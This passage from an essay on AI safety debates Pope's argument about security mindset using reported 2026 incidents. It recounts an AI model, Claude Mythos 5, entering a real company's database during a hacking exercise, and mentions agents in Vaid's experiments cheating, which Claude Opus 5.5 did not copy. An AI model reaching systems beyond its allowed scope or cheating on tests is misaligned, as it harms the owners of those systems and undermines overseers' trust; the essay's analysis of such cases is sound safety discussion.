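The 2026 incidents are harder to reconcile with Pope's point about where hostile pressure comes from, which he made about chatbots. Claude Mythos 5 had no malicious user when it entered a real company's database during a hacking exercise. Anthropic found no hidden goal, so this was not the adversary that Pope concedes would change the argument. But whether the model had a hidden goal made no difference to anyone defending the database. Security mindset therefore seems right for the limits placed around an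 agent, whether or not it is a good guide to training.

The agents that behaved well support Pope's argument. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat, and Pope would expect a well-trained model to turn away from temptation like this. However, the test was narrow, and nobody was looking for a situation that would make the model cheat.
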